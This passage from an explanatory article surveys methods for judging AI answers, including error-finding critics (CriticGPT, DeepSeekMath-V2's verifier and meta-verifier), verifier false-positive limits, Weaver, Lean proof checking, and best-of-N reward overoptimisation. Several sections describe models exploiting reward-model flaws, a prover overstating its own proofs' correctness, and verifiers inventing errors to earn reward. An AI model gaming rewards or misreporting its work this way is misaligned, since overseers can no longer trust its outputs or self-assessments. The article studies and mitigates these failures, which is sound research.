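The second remedy is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes". This is P(True) with the judge in place of the answerer. The third is a probe, a simple linear model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations just before it gives a grade. These methods matched or beat ordinary prompting, and the gains were consistent when ranking several answers to the same query. Weighted grades correlated best with true quality when the judge rated one answer at a time. Probes were useful where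 the judge's output probabilities were badly calibrated, but they need training data and access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer.

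## Finding errors instead of giving a score: DeepSeekMath-V2

If a judge writes that the tenant's letter gives the wrong date for the end of the tenancy, the tenant can check the date against the lease, and the chatbot can correct the letter. Nobody can check a score of 7 out of 10 this way. An error finder estimates quality from the errors it reports, and if a thorough search finds none, the answer is probably good. Translators already mark errors this way under MQM. Developers have taken this approach furthest in mathematics and code, where one wrong line can make the whole answer wrong.

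### From whole solutions to single steps

The first verifiers for mathematics gave only a score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, and trained a model to judge whether a solution was right. Their system generated many solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy, but a low score did not show where a solution had gone wrong.

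In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI scored each step of a solution. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), they were the first to show that this improves mathematical reasoning. Researchers call a model that scores steps a process reward model. Multiplying the step scores is one way to score the whole solution. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole solution has a 67% chance.

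Labelling steps by hand is slow, so later groups automated it. A model completes the solution many times from each step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known final answer. GenPRM (2025) writes out its reasoning before it labels a step, so it explains the error as well as locating it.

Step scorers have struggled on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than general models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. Training a model to maximise their scores is also risky because, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the model can learn to exploit their systematic mistakes.

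### CriticGPT: bugs caught and bugs invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that criticises code in plain words. It reads a question and the program written in answer, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each.

Ordinary answers made poor training data, since many contain no serious bug and raters struggle to confirm obscure complaints. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. It also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT against that reward model.

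CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, but so did the chance of an invented bug or a trivial complaint. To control this trade-off, OpenAI searched over 28 draft critiques per program and chose the one with the highest value of

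$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $h$ is the number of quoted passages. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, though still more than contractors who worked without it.

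OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When people reviewed the answers the critic had flagged, they found that the reported problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, so about three-quarters of the flags made no large difference. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This doesn't show that the critic helps people find four times as many errors, because the 24% covers only flagged answers.

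### How DeepSeek trained its proof verifier

An invented bug wastes some of a programmer's time, but it can do more damage when another model learns directly from the reports and no person reads them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to train a model this way to write proofs. Developers usually reward a model for matching the known final answer to a math problem, but many proofs have no final answer. Faulty reasoning can also reach a right answer, and models trained on final answers often judged invalid proofs to be valid.

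The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, had an earlier model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the grading rules, but no model solution. It lists the errors it finds and then gives a score $s'$. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for coming close to the mathematician's score $s$:

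$$1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward doesn't depend on whether the errors the verifier reports are real. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its induction step fails. A verifier that objects to a correct definition instead and gives 0 still receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a report full of invented errors no longer received the full reward.

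The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could be the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues described in translation.

As the prover (the model that writes the proofs) improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training data. Confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, so DeepSeek automated the grading. The verifier writes several independent reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported error several times and decides by majority. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported error holds up, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

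This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Its weakness is that the label 1 means only that no search found an error. If the verifier can't detect some kind of mistake, proofs that contain it enter the training data as perfect.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When DeepSeek prompted the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The reward therefore covers both parts. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the prover gives its own proof, and $m$ a rating of the self-assessment by the meta-verifier's standards. If the answer follows the required format, the reward is

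$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table gives the highest reward possible in each case, with $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the prover assesses it candidly and 0 if the prover presents it as perfect. Fixing the error before answering is rewarded more than either, which encourages the prover to search its own draft for mistakes. However, honesty is measured by agreement with the verifier, so a prover that reports a fatal flaw the verifier missed receives 0.76 instead of 1.

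### Searching for a proof that passes every check

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every round, the system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight reports from its checks, favoring reports of errors. The model rewrites the proof once for each report, which makes 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

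Running 64 checks helps catch errors that are easy to overlook. If a single check misses a flaw 90% of the time and the checks are independent, all 64 miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model cannot recognise the flaw at all, more checks won't help. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject good proofs, since one that passes each check 99% of the time passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

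| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---:|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90 that year. DeepSeek had mathematical experts grade the model's highest-scoring proofs, so these are not official contest scores.

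The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works at this level, although it comes from only 24 problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but that is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

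### The limit set by false positives

Suppose a system samples answers until a verifier accepts one. A share $p$ of the answers is right, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. On each draw, the system accepts a right answer with probability $pt$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise it draws again, with probability $r = 1 - pt - (1-p)f$. The chance that the answer it finally accepts is right is

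$$pt\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{pt}{1-r} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The result does not depend on how many answers the system samples. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, accuracy is 79% if $p=0.3$ but only 32% if $p=0.05$.

The same result looks simpler as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by $t/f$, which is 9 in this example. To reach 90% accuracy when $p=0.05$, the ratio would have to be 171. With $t=0.9$, the verifier could accept only about one in 190 wrong answers.

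*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows this limit in code. It used the original test suites of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much longer suites to measure true quality. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the longer ones. Some weak models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples. The formula predicts this pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass the original tests, because a weaker model has a lower $p$.

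More sampling can even lower the average accuracy of the accepted answers, because easy queries get an accepted answer quickly and hard ones remain. If half the queries have $p=0.3$ and half have $p=0.05$, with the same verifier as before, 66% of the answers accepted on the first draw are right. This falls to 56% if the system continues until every query has an accepted answer.

Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for every wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computing. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one, the best number could be zero.

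DeepSeek's search can partly avoid this limit because it starts each new proof from a reported error instead of drawing again from the same supply of answers. Unlike a bare score, an error report identifies what to fix, so $p$ can rise from round to round if the reports are accurate.

### How often current models accept invalid proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured $t$ and $f$ for models from the past year on 888 proofs, written by models and checked by experts, for problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to these figures.

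| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Accuracy if $p=0.3$ | Accuracy if $p=0.05$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 44% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 40% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the most valid proofs, but it also accepted so many invalid ones that its accuracy would be the lowest. Yet it was the second-best model at writing undergraduate proofs, so being good at writing proofs does not guarantee that a model can check them well. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so these models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

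The models also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' findings. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses the same problem. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier to match the experts' explanations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. On held-out proofs, their verifier did much better than GPT-5.5.

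Research-level proofs are a harder test, and few experts can grade them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a set of 16 such proofs in which mathematicians found 24 errors. A verifier gets credit for finding an error only if it correctly explains what is wrong.

References can contain errors too. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 after a human review.

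### Bugs that nobody has listed

Models that judge code often make the opposite mistake and reject programs that work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found high rates of false rejection on three benchmarks, and more elaborate prompts raised them. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6–7% of buggy programs but rejected a moderate to high share of correct ones.

Invented bugs are hard to count in a large program because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after January 2025. Coding agents based on ten models searched the January 2025 versions of those projects for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings were on the list.

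Most of the other findings were also real bugs. Paina and colleagues had a panel of judge models try to trigger a sample of the reported bugs with realistic input, and the panel confirmed 84% of those not on the list. A human grader agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts, excluding inconclusive cases. Because the reference list was incomplete, the agents looked about ten times less precise than they were.

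The trade-off seen with CriticGPT was much weaker here. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reported 6,636 findings instead of 2,027 and caught 17.3% of the listed bugs instead of 5.3%. The share of its findings that were on the list stayed at about 7%.

The agents missed many omissions. Missing support for some kind of input accounted for 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only 8% of the agents' findings. Wrong calculations and comparisons accounted for 10% of the fixes and 19% of the findings. Judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* had similar trouble with reports that left something out.

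*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on code review. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bugs found, was 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real proposed changes. An incomplete list of true bugs may explain some of this drop, but the drop is still a reason for caution about results on inserted bugs, including CriticGPT's. Combining several models did not improve the reviews.

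### Weaver: combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had more success combining verifiers. Their method, Weaver, picks an answer using up to 33 reward models and judge models. If verifiers make independent mistakes, their likelihood ratios multiply. For example, suppose 5% of answers are right ($p=0.05$) and each of three verifiers accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An answer that a given verifier accepts is then right 14% of the time, while an answer that all three accept is right 59% of the time.

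A plain average would give a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. Weaver instead turns each score into a yes or no vote, drops the least useful verifiers and estimates how accurate the others are. It needs hardly any labels for this. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, any agreement beyond chance must come from whether the answer is right. For the votes $S_i$ and $S_j$ of two verifiers, with $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one,

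$$P(S_i,S_j) = P(S_i|Y{=}1)P(S_j|Y{=}1)P(Y{=}1) + P(S_i|Y{=}0)P(S_j|Y{=}0)P(Y{=}0)$$

Counting votes gives the left side. Labels for 1% of the queries, sometimes only five to ten, give an estimate of $P(Y{=}1)$. Each pair of verifiers provides more equations, and Weaver chooses the accuracies that best fit them all. It then returns the answer most likely to be right given the verifiers' votes.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

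| Method of choosing | GPQA Diamond | Average of four |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answer | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Majority vote | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 49.7 | 72.7 |
| Weaver | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver scored close to what perfect selection would, and slightly beat OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model of the time, which averaged 86.7 with one answer per question. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to predict their combined score. The small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance with 99.97% less computing for verification.

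Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting a separate version of Weaver to each level of difficulty, measured by the share of a query's answers that are correct. This is hard to do in real use because a system without references would have to estimate that share.

Weaver addresses the objection from Stroebl and colleagues by raising $t/f$, but it still performs worse when $p$ is low. On competition problems from AIMO 2024, where few of the sampled answers were right, Weaver had trouble selecting a correct one. Adding more verifiers also brought diminishing gains, because verifiers tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

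### When a program can check the proof

If $f=0$, the formula gives 100% accuracy for any $p$ above zero, and rejecting some right answers only increases the number of attempts needed. Machine-checked proof comes close to this ideal. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, the writer states a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks the proof. The kernel is the part that users have to trust, so a proof can come from a person or a model (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*).

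In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The release showed the difference between estimating and checking. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so many attempts probably failed, and false acceptances do the most harm when right answers are rare.

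OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

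A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena gives the example of a statement resembling Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

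A more likely problem is that a proof is valid but proves something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Its code proves one of the paper's corollaries, which Xena calls impressive in itself, but not the conjecture.

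Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the one in words. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, comes with a notice that this comparison needs human verification. The comparison can be a lot of work. For example, the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. If a model does the comparison, the result is again a quality estimate, but it covers only the statement and its definitions, since Lean checks the proof.

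## Best-of-N selection with a reward model: an audit of 65 pairings

Most answers, including the letter about the tenant's deposit, come with no proof that a program could check. In these cases, developers often generate $N$ answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger $N$ brings in more good candidates but also more that the reward model overrates, and at some point the harm can outweigh the gain.

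### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring this with human raters is expensive because every point on the curve takes many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined true quality as its score. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used the smaller models to select among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

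As $N$ grew, the small model's score for the chosen answers kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence from the original model. It is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made each answer. For best-of-N it depends only on $N$:

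$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If $d$ is the square root of this and the original model's gold score counts as zero, the gold score after selection closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly errors cancel the gain. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, it peaks at 1.00 with about 147 samples, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The fall is slow because $d$ grows slowly, from 2.43 at 1,000 samples to 3.16 at 60,000.

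The formula was chosen using data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested successfully with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak to a larger number of samples. In the example, halving $\beta$ would move it from 147 samples to about 24 million. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. A larger answering model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at about the same $d$.

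Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model against the small reward models. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original had about the same effect as stopping the training early. They thought this result might depend on their settings.

Random noise in the reward can explain disappointing gains, but not necessarily a fall in quality. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected true quality 1 point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were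 always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A gold model learned from people's choices can misjudge what people want, and the experiment can't measure this error because it treats the gold model's score as the truth.

### Which answers a larger N selects

The formula for $R(d)$ describes the fall but doesn't show which errors cause it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from an identity that shows which errors do. The same mathematics underlies *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025).

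Take one query and imagine all the answers the model might write, in order of their scores. An answer's quantile $u$ is the share of these answers that score lower, so the quantile of a random answer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the answers at quantile $u$. The best of $N$ answers has a quantile below $u$ only if all $N$ answers do, which has probability $u^N$. The derivative, $Nu^{N-1}$, is the probability density of the winner's quantile. The expected quality of the returned answer is therefore

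$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

With $N=1$, the density is flat and $V$ is the average quality. With $N=64$, 47% of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so Landesberg's recalibration of judge scores could not improve selection. The KL formula follows from the same density, since selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$.

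Suppose true quality rises steadily with a reward model's score for the bottom 98% of answers, following $Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.4u$. The top 2% score highly because they exploit a flaw in the model, and their true quality is only 0.2.

| $N$ | Winners from the top 2% | Quality, $V(N)$ | Quality without the defect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.586 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.539 | 0.676 |
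| 64 | 73% | 0.333 | 0.694 |

Best-of-6 works best here, and best-of-64 is much worse than picking an answer at random. The defect would barely show up in an ordinary test. If quality is the chance that an answer is right, the defect lowers rank accuracy only from 63% to 61%.

The value of one more sample has a similar formula:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

A new answer matters only if it beats the current winner. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $N$ answers all fall below quantile $u$ and the new one falls above it. The factor is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the effect of going from 49 to 50 samples depends mostly on whether $Q$ is rising or falling around the 98th percentile.

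Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ changes direction no more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ only rises, more samples never lower $V$. If $Q$ rises and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first $N$ where another sample no longer raises $V$.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that $V$ has at most one turning point whatever the true quality looks like, but it has a counterexample. If $Q$ is 0.3 in the bottom half of the scores, 0.6 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.3 up to the 99th, and 0.6 above that, then $V$ rises from 0.423 at $N=1$ to 0.490 at $N=3$, falls to 0.388 at $N=25$, and climbs to 0.585 at $N=300$. Real reward models may seldom produce a curve like this, but a method that looks for a single peak depends on their not doing so.

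### The tail of the errors

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is the quality plus an independent error. An answer with score $s$ is then either a right answer with an error of $s-1$ or a wrong one with an error of $s$. If $p$ is the probability density of the errors, the odds that the answer is right are

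$$\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

The table gives the resulting chance that an answer is right for three common error distributions, each with scale 1.

| Errors | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |

Gaussian errors become rare so quickly as they grow that a right answer is much more likely than a wrong one to get a very high score. More samples therefore keep helping, though ever more slowly. With Laplace errors, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, so higher scores eventually stop improving the odds that an answer is right, and the accuracy of selection levels off. Student's $t$ has such heavy tails that an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence that the answer is right. In this example,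 best-of-N does best at $N=11$, and with enough samples it does no better than choosing at random.

A reward model that is better on average can still have this problem. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with very heavy tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from 12 samples to 32. The loss after the peak shrank but did not disappear. They also prove that mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into well-behaved ones eventually brings the selected answers back to average quality. This happens at a larger $N$ when the share is smaller, so a test with a limited number of samples can never rule it out.

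Errors that depend on the quality of the answer can do more damage, even when they are Gaussian. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because they include both obvious nonsense and very convincing mistakes. Rank accuracy is 67%, and an answer that scores 2 is right 67% of the time. But an answer that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time, and one that scores 6 is almost never right, because wrong answers' scores vary more and so make up nearly all of the extreme scores. With enough samples, the system almost always returns a wrong answer.

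This also helps to interpret Gao and colleagues' curve. If a reward model's errors are independent of the answers, they can only bring the quality of the selected answers back to the average as N grows. But the formula for the curve eventually falls below zero, which is the original model's level. If the formula holds that far, the reward model's errors must depend on the answers.

### What the audit found

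To see how often real reward models have a bad upper tail, Gui and colleagues used public data from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark. It has 32 answers to each query, written by models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and each answer is marked right or wrong. The five tasks cover mathematics (MATH), hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 pairings.

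The tail excess of a pairing is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32, averaged over the queries. A negative value means that the four highest-scoring answers are less accurate than the full set on average. Six pairings had a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best $N$ | Accuracy lost by $N=32$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
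| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For the last four models in the table, the best $N$ was 1, so any selection made the answers worse. Nemotron was by far the largest of the six, with 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

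Four of these six have a rank accuracy below 50%, and the best is barely above it. The audit therefore offers no clear real example of the situation in the worked example above, where a model ranks most answers well and fails only at the extreme. More reassuringly, 59 of the 65 pairings had no negative tail excess.

The wrong programs that these reward models ranked highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, documentation and an explanation outside the code, but less often included examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores. They also included a deliberately crude estimator that rewarded verbosity, and it had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

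The failures also depended on the answering model. On MBPP+, Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 for answers from Llama 3 8B but −0.127 for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. The sign of the tail excess also varied with the answering model for the other five reward models. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit after changing the answering model, even if the reward model and the task stayed the same.

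### Did the new statistic help?

Gui and colleagues split the queries for each pairing into two halves. If one half showed a negative tail excess, they chose the best cap on $N$ from that half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. A cap clearly improved accuracy in nine of the 130 tests. Tail excess predicted these nine with an AUROC of 0.983, but ordinary rank accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference was within the margin of error. This is no surprise, since the failing models had such low rank accuracy. Whether the top answers are good cannot be determined from the scores alone, and a measure based only on how widely the top scores spread did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.355.

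Tail excess still has an advantage over rank accuracy, because it also estimates which values of $N$ are at risk. But the audit did not test beyond $N=32$, and 32 answers per query are too few to measure the top 1% of scores well. The reward models are also old, and newer ones may fail less often, or only at a larger $N$.

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems and scored them with four newer reward models. In normal use, none showed a statistically clear decline up to $N=256$. One of them, the Tulu 3 reward model, did decline when given the answers without the questions. On MATH-500, it peaked at $N=4$ and lost 6 percentage points by $N=256$. When they kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder in place of the question, the drop was under 1 point and no longer significant, so the unusual format probably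 caused much of the decline.

### Benchmark scores as predictors

Most developers choose a reward model from a benchmark leaderboard instead of running an audit. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to make that choice more reliable. About 70% of its 1,865 queries are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

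When the paper came out in 2025, the best reward model, from Skywork, averaged 84.1%, but it scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge beat Skywork's model in mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%, but did worse on average. One of the benchmark's six parts tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. If the query asks for a colour of the rainbow, the scores for "red" and "green" should differ by less than the scores for any right answer and a wrong one.

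Across reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N selection. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores produced larger gains from best-of-N in code and mathematics. *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, compared 26 reward models. In one of its tests, people rated each of the 32 candidate answers. Its scores predicted success in selection better when people, rather than GPT-4o, had labelled the benchmark's answers.

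A good benchmark is therefore a sensible way to choose between reward models, but developers can't use it to decide how many answers to sample. In RewardBench 2, the reward model picks the best of four answers, and four answers rarely include one with the extreme scores that decide best-of-64 selection. In the worked example, the defect in the top 2% lowers quality by 0.04 for best-of-4 and by 0.36 for best-of-64.

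The benchmark was less helpful for choosing a reward model to train with. Malik and colleagues found that results could be much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

### Capping N or softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of answers sampled. Across all 65 pairings, this improved accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of only 0.0085, because most pairings had nothing to fix. In the six with a bad upper tail, it improved accuracy by 0.092.

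Soft selection keeps all the candidates but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

With rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and $\lambda=1$, the three answers are chosen with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If $\lambda$ is 0, each answer is equally likely to be chosen, and if it is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. In the audit, a version that used ranks instead of rewards gained 0.0068 across all pairings and 0.092 in the six bad ones, about the same as the cap.

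Khalaf and colleagues provide HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing $\lambda$ or $N$. It takes a sample of answers with both their rewards and their true quality, and finds the setting at which more selection stops improving true quality. For best-of-N this means solving

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

which sets the derivative of $V$ to zero. In the worked example, the solution rounds to 6.

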